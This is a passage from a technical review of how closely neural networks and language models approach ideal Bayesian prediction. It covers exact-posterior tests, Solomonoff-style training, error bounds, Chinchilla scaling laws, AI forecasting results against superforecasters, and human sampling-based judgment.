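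A transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an average KL error of 0.0012 bits on this task. In a second task, every sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols, and began with an encoding of that model's probabilities. A transformer of about the same size had an error of 0.00016 bits. In a third task, a transformer with 857,000 parameters received six noisy examples of a linear function and predicted another value, with an error of 0.049 bits.

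The first two errors may be somewhat too low. Agarwal and colleagues also report how much of the probability the network assigned differently from the exact calculation: 0.027 in the first task and 0.018 in the second. By a standard inequality, these differences imply KL errors of at least 0.0021 and 0.0009 bits. The two sets of figures can't both be right, but the forecasts are close to ideal by either set.

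The researchers also compared four kinds of network, adding a recall task in which the network saw 16 pairs of symbols and then had to supply the partners of some of them. Besides transformers and LSTMs, they tested Mamba, a recurrent network whose way of updating its summary depends on the input, and a plain feedforward network, which received the whole history as one flat input. The errors in the table are average differences between the uncertainty (entropy) of the network's forecasts and that of the exact ones:

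| Network | Random functions, error in bits | Hidden Markov models, error in bits | Recall, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | About chance |

For the random functions, an LSTM only has to record which outputs have appeared, which fits in a fixed-size summary. For hidden Markov models, it has to update the probability of each state after every symbol, using transition probabilities that are new in each sequence. In the recall task, it has to store every pair, because the pairs that matter aren't known until the questions come. A transformer can look back at the pairs instead.

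Agarwal and colleagues present these results as what each design achieved with standard training, and don't claim that an LSTM could never do better. In their main test on hidden Markov models, a transformer of nearly the same size as the one in the table had an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than that transformer's error. Mamba's lead over the transformer in that column may therefore come from details of training. The LSTM's failure is more convincing because its results hardly varied over five training runs.

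A network can closely match the ideal predictor at the training length without having learned to update in general. The transformer had trained on sequences with 20 predictions, and its error rose to 0.029 bits on sequences with 50. The researchers then trained a version without attention, the mechanism for looking back at earlier inputs, in its top two layers. Its error was only 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits at 50 predictions. For comparison, the greatest possible uncertainty about five symbols is 2.32 bits.

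### Choosing between classes of hypotheses

In those tasks, all the functions came from one class. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tested whether transformers can also work out which of two classes a function belongs to. For each sequence, a fair coin toss determined whether the function came from a special class or from all the one-to-one functions on 16 symbols.

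One special class contained the functions that swap symbols in pairs, so that if 3 goes to 9, then 9 goes to 3. About two million of the 21 trillion functions do this. Suppose the network sees both of those pairs. If the function swaps symbols, the first pair has a probability of 1/15, since a symbol cannot be its own partner, and the second is then certain. If the function is arbitrary, the probabilities are 1/16 and 1/15. The two pairs together are therefore 16 times as likely if the function swaps symbols, which raises the probability that it does from 1/2 to 16/17, or 94 per cent.

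A transformer with 2.8 million parameters matched the uncertainty of the exact forecasts to within 0.011 bits on average. When the researchers renamed the symbols at random for every sequence, the error stayed low, at 0.009 bits, because swapping is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. The network also learned to distinguish functions that swap symbols in pairs from functions that rotate them in groups of three, with an error of about 0.08 bits.

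Arithmetic classes were much harder. One contained the functions that add a fixed number to every symbol, wrapping round after 15. The error was 0.12 bits when the symbols were ordinary numbers, but 1.28 bits when each sequence used new names for them, even though the sequence began with a key to the names. The key leaves the ideal forecasts unchanged, and a few lines of code could look up each symbol and subtract. But a network with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17 bits, and training one with 25 million parameters for 500,000 steps did not help.

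Dalal and colleagues narrowed down the cause with further experiments. When they used arbitrary names but kept them the same across sequences, the error fell to 0.009 bits, so the network could learn arithmetic on unfamiliar symbols as long as each kept its meaning. Another network learned to use the key to translate symbols perfectly. But one that had to translate a symbol, add a number and translate the result back was right only 18.6 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. With this training, the networks could learn the separate steps but not how to combine them.

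The networks failed to learn functions of the form ax + b, with the result wrapping round after 16, even with ordinary numbers. The error was 1.11 bits with 2.8 million parameters and 1.12 bits with 25 million. This result is weaker evidence of a real barrier, because the researchers did not try training for longer or beginning with mostly special functions. On the addition task, a network could make no progress for 80,000 steps and then suddenly succeed, and beginning with mostly special functions made learning about five times faster.

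### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Dalal and colleagues also gave the swapping task to five large language models from 2024 and 2025. The models became less uncertain as evidence accumulated, as they should, but their average errors ranged from 0.55 bits for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.07 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's error of 0.60 bits was about 55 times that of the small transformer.

The researchers warn that the comparison is uneven. The small transformer had trained on exactly this task, and they could read all its probabilities, but they had to estimate the language models' forecasts from the five most probable answers or from 20 sampled ones. More fundamentally, the prompts said that the function was one-to-one, but not that half of the functions swapped symbols in pairs. An exact Bayesian with a different prior would also have missed the benchmark. The comparison therefore shows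 that the language models did not share the experimenters' prior, and gives only weak evidence about how well they update.

Another test avoids this problem because it does not depend on the prior. When the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian's forecast for the toss after next must equal the forecast for the next toss. This is called the martingale property. With the two coins, the forecast for heads on the first toss is 0.65. The forecast for the second toss will be 0.685 after a head and 0.586 after a tail, and the average of these, weighted by 0.65 and 0.35, is again 0.65. Genewein and colleagues report that Falck and colleagues tested leading language models for this property and found systematic violations.

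Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian forecasts only at the optimum of training, so the violations measure how far real models are from it. This is correct, but it means the theory by itself predicts nothing about any actual model. A second possible defence is that language models learn from text in which order nearly always matters. A model that gives some weight to the possibility that order also matters in a list of coin tosses can violate the property and still be Bayesian. The violations therefore refute the claim that these models are ideal predictors for coin-like data, but not the claim that they approximate a mixture over some wider class.

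### Training on the outputs of random programs

The training distribution determines which mixture a network can learn to imitate, so a broad enough distribution would in principle lead to Solomonoff's universal mixture. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this by training networks on the outputs of random programs, which follow that mixture. To make this feasible, they stopped each program after 1,000 steps, gave it 200 memory cells and limited its output to 256 symbols.

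Most random programs do nothing interesting. The researchers made interesting programs 137 times more common by changing the probabilities of the instructions. Under mild conditions, the mixture remains universal after this change.

The researchers had no exact forecasts to compare the networks with, unlike in their experiments with context trees. Instead, they removed superfluous instructions from each program and used its shortened length to calculate an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss. All the networks had losses below this limit, without seeing the programs. But the limit is loose, so this does not show how close the networks came to the ideal. Larger networks had lower losses, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict.

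Transformers trained only on program outputs also gained a little accuracy on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Length was again a weakness, as transformers trained directly on context trees or on those 15 tasks did poorly on sequences four times as long as the training ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues do not claim that their networks are universal predictors. A program that runs for 1,000 steps may need 1,000 operations in succession, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers, although it can sometimes find shortcuts.

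Writing out intermediate steps can help, as with rule 54. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to execute random programs in a simplified programming language, one written step at a time. It could then run human-written programs, including ones that multiply binary numbers and solve satisfiability problems. However, this transformer was given the program, whereas a Bayesian predictor has to infer the program from its output.

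Other researchers use random computation as preparation for real data. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, found that networks learned real-world data faster and generalised better if they were first trained on random computation. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a generator searches for programs that are useful for training, in a minimal language modelled on that of Grau-Moya and colleagues, and a learner trains on the bytes these programs print. The programs can read random input, so one program can represent a random environment.

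Solomonoff's theory describes prediction within one sequence, whereas a network learns from a dataset of sequences. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proposes an ideal forecaster for this situation, which begins with a mixture over all universal mixtures and revises the weights after each sequence. Its total excess error is at most the complexity of the process that generates the dataset. If that complexity is 1,000 bits, the average excess over a million sequences is at most 0.001 bits per sequence. No program can carry out this ideal either, but it is a standard for training on a dataset, as Solomonoff's mixture is for prediction within a sequence.

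### How a small average error can hide a large one

Nearly all these tests measure average performance over many sequences. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out what a good average guarantees in a single environment. Let η be the network's expected extra log loss, in bits, compared with the mixture over a whole sequence. In an environment with prior weight w, the network's total expected KL error is at most

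1.58 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w) bits,

where 1.58 stands for e/(e − 1). The exact mixture's error is at most log₂(1/w), so the term η/w is the price of approximation. For w = 2⁻²⁰ and η = 0.01, the mixture's limit is 20 bits. But η/w is 10,486, and the network's limit is about 16,600 bits.

Errors of this order are possible. To show this, Li and Teng use a *rare prefix*, an opening that the mixture considers very improbable but that is certain in one environment. Suppose there are 2²⁰ equally likely environments, each of which prints its own 20-bit code and then a fixed sequence of its own:

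1. The exact mixture loses 20 bits on the code. It then knows the environment and loses nothing more.
2. Take a network that makes the same forecasts, except that after one particular code it gives each of the next 10,485 symbols a probability of one half.
3. That code opens only one sequence in 1,048,576. Each changed forecast therefore adds 2⁻²⁰ bits to the average loss, and all of them together add just under 0.01 bits.
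4. In the environment with that code, the network makes every one of the changed forecasts and loses 10,485 bits more than the mixture.

Shorter sequences would not remove the danger, because a single forecast that gave the right symbol a probability of 2^(−10,485) would have the same effect on both losses. Li and Teng prove that, for the universal mixture, infinitely many environments allow an error of order η/w. The weight w is about 2^(−K) for an environment of Kolmogorov complexity K, so the possible error grows exponentially with K. The exact mixture's error grows at most linearly with K.

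The theorem concerns the worst network with a given η, and training may not produce it. But training offers few chances to correct errors in rare environments. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on 64 million sequences. About 61 of them would come from an environment with weight 2⁻²⁰, and probably none from one with weight 2⁻³⁰.

The network's excess log loss, averaged over environments according to their prior weights, is η, as explained in the first section. Li and Teng prove a similar result for total squared error, the sum of the squared differences between forecast and true probabilities: the average excess is at most 0.693η, or 0.007 in the example. Large errors must therefore be rare. With an η of 0.01, the network could make 10,485 wasted guesses in one environment, or ten in each of about 1,000 environments, but not thousands in many environments at once.

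The average guarantee depends on the error measure. It fails for the measure that Legg and colleagues used for the universal mixture, which compares the square roots of probabilities, because the mixture does not minimise average error by that measure. Suppose a sequence is all ones with probability 3/4 and all zeros otherwise. The mixture's first forecast for a one is 0.75, but a forecast of 0.9 has a lower average error by this measure.

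These results affect what we can conclude from the tests with exact posteriors. In the task with random functions, a KL error of 0.0012 bits on each of 19 predictions gives an η of about 0.02 bits. Each function has a prior weight of 1/20!, so η/w is about 5 × 10¹⁶, and the theorem rules out almost no failure on a particular function. A hidden failure is still unlikely here because the same simple rule, eliminating used outputs, works for every function. Natural text has no such uniformity. In the failure on addition with renamed symbols, η itself was large because half of the training sequences came from the class that the network failed to recognise.

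### When the mix of environments changes

People often use a network on a different mix of tasks from the one it trained on. Suppose that no environment is more than C times as common in use as it was in training. Li and Teng prove that the network's average excess in total squared error, compared with an ideal predictor that knows the new mix, is then at most

0.693 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

For η = 0.01, this gives:

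| Largest increase in frequency, C | Limit on average excess squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.007 |
| 16 | 4.0 |
| 1,024 | 28 |
| 1,048,576 | 7,900 |

The last row includes the case of using the network only in an environment that had a weight of 2⁻²⁰ in training. Between the extremes, the limit grows slowly at first, so moderate changes in the mix do limited harm.

The theorem also suggests training more often on tasks that are rare but important. If these tasks make up 10 per cent of the training sequences and the original mix makes up the rest, C is at most 10 for the rare tasks, however rare they were in the original data, and the limit is 3.2. For the original mix, C is at most 1/0.9 and the limit is 0.17. Both limits assume that the network reaches the same η on the new training mix. Li and Teng see this result as a reason to combine outputs of random programs with real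 data.

The guarantee is much less useful when the universal computer changes. If the complexities on two computers differ by up to c bits, C can be as large as 4^c. For a difference of 200 bits, C can reach about 10¹²⁰, which makes the limit meaningless for any η that a real network could achieve.

A network trained on limited data may also give zero probability to something that happened not to occur in training, which makes its expected KL error infinite. Li and Teng avoid this by using squared error, and prove that the part of the error due to limited data shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. However, the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If that probability is 2⁻²⁰, the proof guarantees an improvement only after more than 500 billion sequences. The proof therefore does not show that any real dataset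 is large enough to make this part of the error small.

A trainer who can sort the training sequences into categories can control the error in each category separately, not only the overall average. If the network has a small gap η within a category, its average excess squared error there is at most 0.693η, however rare the category is. The network doesn't need the category labels after training. But this protects only categories identified in advance, and the network's predictions can still be badly wrong in a rare environment within a large category.

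## Language models: what more computation buys

Ordinary text, unlike the artificial tasks of the previous section, has no known ideal forecast to compare with a network's. But researchers can measure how quickly a network's log loss falls as they increase the resources used to train it. A language model reads text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of data and the computation used in training, in some cases across more than seven orders of magnitude. Such a relationship, called a *scaling law*, describes how much forecasts improve with a given increase in resources.

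### Splitting a budget between size and data

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the log loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model sees in training. The term A/N^α is the extra loss due to the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data.

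Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with less data. The best split follows from a small change:

1. Make the model one per cent larger and reduce the data by one per cent, which leaves C almost unchanged.
2. The size term falls by about α per cent of its value, and the data term rises by about β per cent of its value.
3. At the best split these changes cancel, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
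4. Together with ND = C/6, this makes the best N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). Both loss terms then shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

If α and β are about equal, model size and data should each grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the compute budget.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, for losses in natural units. In bits, these constants give the following results for two budgets a hundredfold apart:

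| | 6 × 10²¹ operations | 6 × 10²³ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of parameters | 7.0 billion | 74 billion |
| Best number of tokens | 144 billion | 1.36 trillion |
| E | 2.62 bits | 2.62 bits |
| Loss from limited size | 0.26 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Loss from limited training | 0.25 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Total loss per token | 3.13 bits | 2.85 bits |

A hundred times as much computation closes 56 per cent of the gap between a model's loss and E. Each halving of the gap multiplies the computation required by about 49.

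These figures assume that model size and training data grow together. If all the extra computation went into a larger model and the data stayed at 144 billion tokens, only 41 per cent of the gap would close. Even an infinitely large network trained on those tokens would have a gap of 0.25 bits, larger than the 0.23-bit gap of the 74-billion-parameter model in the table.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this split is best only for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of training computation. A smaller model is better if it will be used heavily. According to the formula, a model half the size of the one in the last column reaches the same loss if it trains on 2.5 times as many tokens. Training then takes 26 per cent more computation, but each forecast takes about half as much as with the larger model.

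### How the advice changed

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended training very large models on relatively little data and stopping well before the loss levelled off. Under their law, a developer with 100 times as much computation should train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and data roughly tenfold each. They pointed out that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, too few to show a slight curve in the trend. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that the earlier advice was based on the early stages of training, which favoured large models.

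Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla. It used as much computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much training data. Chinchilla had a lower loss on every part of a large collection of texts, and answered 67.6 per cent of questions correctly on a test covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent. The corrected formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss would be only about 0.03 bits per token lower. A small improvement in average loss can thus accompany a substantial improvement in test scores, although Chinchilla's better training algorithm may account for part of the difference.

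The constants published in 2022 were wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best split of computation between parameters and training data in three ways. Two implied about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for Chinchilla, but the third, a fitted formula, implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the position and colour of dots in a published chart, refitted the formula, and also got about 20. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the data exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. Margins of error as narrow as the original ones would have required some 600,000 training runs.

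The correction raised the estimate of E from 2.44 to 2.62 bits. The new estimate has a standard error of about 0.04 bits, nearly a fifth of the remaining gap at the larger budget in the table. We therefore know the total loss at a tested budget much more precisely than how much of that loss more computation could remove.

Later work supports the general advice but not universal constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis and found that its guidance still held. But *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) fitted models trained on educational web pages and found exponents of 0.205 for model size and 0.236 for data. With those exponents, a hundredfold increase in compute closes only 40 per cent of the gap.

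The form of the law is also in dispute. *Skaling* (2026) adds an exponent that links the size and data terms, and its recommended ratio of tokens to parameters differs from the 2022 form's by a factor of 100 at the largest budgets. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) replaces the sum of the two terms with the larger one, so increasing one resource far beyond the other brings no benefit. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses a shortage of text. It distinguishes the number of different tokens from the total processed in training, which is higher when training repeats data, and adds a term for overfitting.

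Researchers often have too few training runs to choose between competing scaling laws. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines this "Rashomon effect", where different constants fit the same runs about equally well. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines biases introduced by a common fitting method, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget. The parabola is accurate only near the minimum. Scaling laws are therefore a good guide for budgets close to those already tested, but a much weaker one for budgets thousands of times larger.

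### What the floor means

E is extrapolated from one family of networks, and it depends on the input those networks receive and what they can compute. It may therefore differ from the entropy of natural text, the randomness that no forecaster could remove, although Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the two should correspond.

The length of the context affects how well a language model can predict. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that the entropy of the next token cannot rise as the forecaster sees more of the preceding text. A character's name may be unpredictable from the last sentence but obvious from the previous chapter, and more parameters and training data cannot make up for not seeing that chapter. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) used contexts of 512 bytes and extrapolates to a floor on loss of 0.593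 bits per byte. The best model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638, so on this estimate only 7 per cent of its loss was removable at that context length. A longer context could lower the floor.

The estimated floor also depends on the choice of formula. For models of program code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports a floor near zero with a law called Farseer and a large one with the 2022 form. The paper defends the low floor by arguing that almost any long enough passage occurs only once in a finite collection, so the collection leaves no doubt about what follows. This is a good argument about text the model has already seen, but it doesn't show that new text has no randomness, because a passage that occurs only once can still continue in several ways as far as a new reader knows. Since the two formulas give such different floors, we can learn little about the limit from the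 measured losses.

Limited computation can also make predictable text look random. If some of the documents contained long outputs of a pseudorandom generator, E would include a network's loss on them, although an ideal Bayesian predictor would avoid nearly all of that loss. In this respect, E is closer to the time-bounded entropy of the cellular automata than to the true randomness of text.

Even an ideal Bayesian predictor would have a loss above E, because it also has to learn from limited data. A network's gap above E is therefore larger than its shortfall from the ideal predictor. The term B/D^β combines the unavoidable loss from limited data with any loss from the network's inefficient use of that data, and the formula cannot separate the two.

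### Forecasts of world events

People usually want forecasts of events rather than tokens. The questions in ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, are about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Each round has 500 questions, half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and half generated automatically from databases, such as those of share prices or armed conflicts.

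The test uses the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. The leaderboard now adjusts for question difficulty and converts the result to a *Brier Index*, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster gets 100 and an uninformed guess corresponds to 50, according to Epoch AI.

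The comparison group consists of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The methods of adjustment have changed, so the following scores are comparable only within a row:

| Results | Leading AI | Superforecasters | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human comparison, 2024 (Brier score) | 0.122 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| October 2025 (adjusted Brier score) | 0.101 | 0.081 | 22nd on the leaderboard |
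| August 2026, market questions only (Brier Index) | 76.6 | 75.6 | – |

The first row comes from *Foresight Arena* (2026), the second from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, and the third from *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the test's data. The leading system in August, from the company Cassi AI, combined several language models with web searches. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that this system and others from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall.

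The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who forecast in July 2024, on different questions from those the new systems answered. The company Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems were being compared with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, and the institute itself says its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

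Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid this problem, because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same period. Metaculus compares the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best bots, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and negative scores mean the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 on 99 questions in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for that summer, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals, scored individually, still beat every bot. In another Metaculus contest that ended in September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

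Together, these results are convincing evidence that the best AI systems forecast as well as the best people on ordinary questions about the next few months. The AI systems may not match people on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported in November that experts still expected top superforecasters to do better than AI on those.

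Machines and people might be equally accurate because both are close to the limit of what is predictable. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses an argument for this by Daniel Reeves. In a 2010 study Reeves co-wrote, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports and 6 per cent on film receipts. The reply is that sports leagues deliberately keep teams closely matched, so even excellent information can improve forecasts only a little. The markets' advantage over a model that used the teams' records was half as large as that model's advantage over one that used only which team was playing at home. The reply is persuasive about the 2010 figures, but neither it nor Reeves's argument shows where the limit is, because, as with E, comparing existing forecasters cannot show how well a much better one would do.

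### Changing one resource at a time

The leading systems combine search, long reasoning and averaging, so their scores don't show what each contributes. xAI's late-2025 entry, for example, searched the web and averaged eight forecasts. Earlier research suggests that search helps a lot. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites one study in which single models without search did little better than chance, and another in which systems with search approached the accuracy of human crowds. However, the two studies used different models and methods.

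In a cleaner experiment, ForecastBench runs its baseline models twice on the same market questions, changing only whether they are given the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 runs. The median score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50 per cent, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models lost some of the gain by departing from it.

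Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was demonstrably more accurate once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Forecasters can still use the price as a check. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that an earlier Cassi system reviewed its forecasts that differed greatly from the market price, which improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01.

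For reasoning length, Metaculus ran two models at their default setting and at a higher one, with the same prompt and the same news service. The scores measure accuracy relative to Metaculus's other bots on 297 questions, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Default reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.47 (3.68 to 9.26) | 8.62 (5.12 to 12.11) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.20 (2.88 to 9.52) | 8.94 (6.35 to 11.53) |

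GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both did better with more reasoning, but the gains could be due to chance. At the higher reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.1 beat GPT-5.2 by 2.7 points, about as much as either model gained from the extra reasoning. Since the bots answered the same questions, comparing them question by question would be more informative than comparing their separate intervals.

Averaging helps to the extent that forecasters make different mistakes. If k forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, averaging reduces the expected squared error to a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/k of a single forecast's. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging four forecasts reduces it to 85 per cent and averaging ten reduces it to 82 per cent, but it never falls below 80 per cent. Bots that rely on similar models and read the same news probably share many errors.

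The Metaculus results fit this pattern, although Metaculus combined most forecasts by taking the median. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of the best two to ten bots all scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. After the first few good forecasts, adding a different source of information is likely to help more than adding another similar forecast.

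### Markets of unequal forecasters

The models in the ForecastBench experiment benefited from work that traders had already done. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) studies what happens to prices when the traders themselves use forecasting algorithms of unequal power. In Shimao's model, all investors can read the same public record of past prices, payouts and economic statistics. Their algorithms have different limits on memory and operations, so the stronger ones extract more from the record. Each investor also has a private clue about the asset, such as news of a supplier's orders. Their trades, together with some random buying and selling, set the price.

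An investor's trade responds to the clue in proportion to β/(γv), where β is how much the clue changes the forecast of the payoff, v is the uncertainty that remains and γ is the investor's aversion to risk. Suppose that γ is 1, public analysis leaves a variance of 1 in the asset's underlying value, the clue has an error variance of 1, and the payoff has a further unpredictable variance of 1. Then β is 0.5, v is 1.5 and the ratio is 0.33. If a stronger algorithm halves the variance left by public analysis, β falls to 0.33 and v to 1.33, so the ratio falls to 0.25. The investor forecasts better but trades less on the private clue, so less of its information reaches the price.

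In one numerical example, the precision with which the price reveals private news falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when some investors adopt stronger algorithms, then to 2.07 after investors retrain on the new prices. Much of the second drop can come from investors who never upgraded, because they also retrain on those prices.

At the same time, the price becomes more useful to investors with weak algorithms, because it reflects analysis they could not have done themselves. As stronger algorithms spread through Shimao's simulated market, the price adds about 13 per cent less information to what advanced public analysis provides, but gives a limited observer about 36 per cent more. Similarly, in markets of trained neural networks, seeing the price improves a limited observer's dividend forecasts by 12.4 per cent more than before, and an advanced observer's by 6.8 per cent less.

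Under the model's simplest assumptions, an investor's gain from additional computation equals 1/γ times the information that the extra analysis provides about the payoff, beyond what the investor already knows from the price, the private clue and basic analysis. If competitors' trades have already put the same conclusions into the price, repeating the analysis is worth nothing. As more investors upgrade, the benefit of upgrading falls from 0.0233 to 0.0102 units of money in the numerical market and by 44 per cent in the neural one. Scaling laws have no equivalent effect, because the text that a language model predicts stays the same whatever other forecasters compute.

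The exact formula assumes normally distributed signals and investors too small to move the price. The neural results come from only three training runs. Shimao also looked at 58,807 quarterly earnings results of US companies. Adding current market data reduced the squared error of a simple statistical model by 0.60 per cent and that of a richer model by 0.14 per cent. This supports the claim that prices help weaker forecasters more, though both effects are small. The earnings analysis does not test whether AI trading has made real prices less revealing about private news.

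## People who judge from a few samples

People often have to forecast from one observation and a few seconds' thought. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked people for such forecasts about familiar things, such as the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes. Other questions covered film takings, life spans, the lengths of poems and the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs. The typical answers were close to those of an ideal Bayesian predictor given the true distribution of each quantity. But individual answers varied a great deal, which started a dispute about what people compute.

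### Everyday predictions

The best forecast depends on the shape of the prior. Film takings follow a power law, with many modest totals and a few enormous ones. Suppose the probability density of a total x is proportional to x^(−γ), and we are equally likely to see the film at any point on the way to its total. The best forecast is then a fixed multiple of the takings so far. If we forecast the median, the multiple is 2^(1/γ). With γ = 1.5 it is 1.59, so the forecast is about $16 million for a film that has taken $10 million and about $159 million for one that has taken $100 million. Life spans cluster around an average, so the best forecast is nearly the same for a child of five as for a child of ten.

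In 2008, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei replied that a group's typical answer can be right even if nobody in it knows the distribution. Suppose each person remembers one cake that baked for more than 45 minutes and answers with its total baking time. About half the answers will be above the median of all such baking times and half below, so the group's median will be close to the ideal forecast. Mozer and his colleagues found that two samples per person could account for the data, and considered this a different kind of process from Bayesian inference.

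Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, agree that individuals use few samples, but argue that this is a sensible way to approximate Bayesian inference. They propose that people can draw possible answers at random, each with its posterior probability, and that they respond after one or a few draws. This is supported by answers to the everyday questions, whose spread closely matched that of the posterior distribution, except for life spans, where the answers were too close together.

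If each person in a group remembered only one case, their answers would have a similar spread. Asking people to guess more than once can help to separate the two explanations, because someone who remembers only one case should give the same answer each time. Vul and colleagues cite research in which people guessed the same obscure quantities more than once, and the errors in their guesses behaved like independent samples. This suggests that people know more than they show in a single answer, although the questions in that research were different.

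Sampling also explains some results on categorisation. In one experiment, over 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories, A and B, and then classified seven test objects. The share of people who chose A for each object was close to a Bayesian average over all possible sorting rules, but each person seemed to follow only one or a few rules. Suppose two rules have posterior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and disagree about every object. If each person samples one rule and keeps to it, 70 per cent will classify all seven objects as the first rule does. If they choose separately for each object, with a 70 per cent chance of following the first rule, only 8 per cent will do so.

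### The return on one sample

Vul and colleagues consider an agent that chooses between two options by drawing k samples and picking the option that most of them favour. Suppose the better option has a 0.7 posterior probability of being correct. An agent with one sample picks it 70 per cent of the time, and is therefore correct with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. With three samples, the majority favours the better option 78.4 per cent of the time, and the agent is correct with probability 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 = 0.61. An agent using exact inference would always pick the better option and be correct with probability 0.7.

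The table also shows the average over all posterior probabilities if each is equally common. The last two columns apply when a sample takes one second, a correct choice earns $1 and a wrong one loses $1.

| Samples | Correct, better option at 0.7 | Correct, average | Earnings per minute if acting takes 4 seconds | Earnings per minute if acting takes 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
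| 1 | 58% | 67% | $4.00 | $0.95 |
| 3 | 61% | 70% | $3.43 | $1.04 |
| 5 | 63% | 71% | $2.86 | $1.03 |
| Exact inference | 70% | 75% | Depends on its speed | Depends on its speed |

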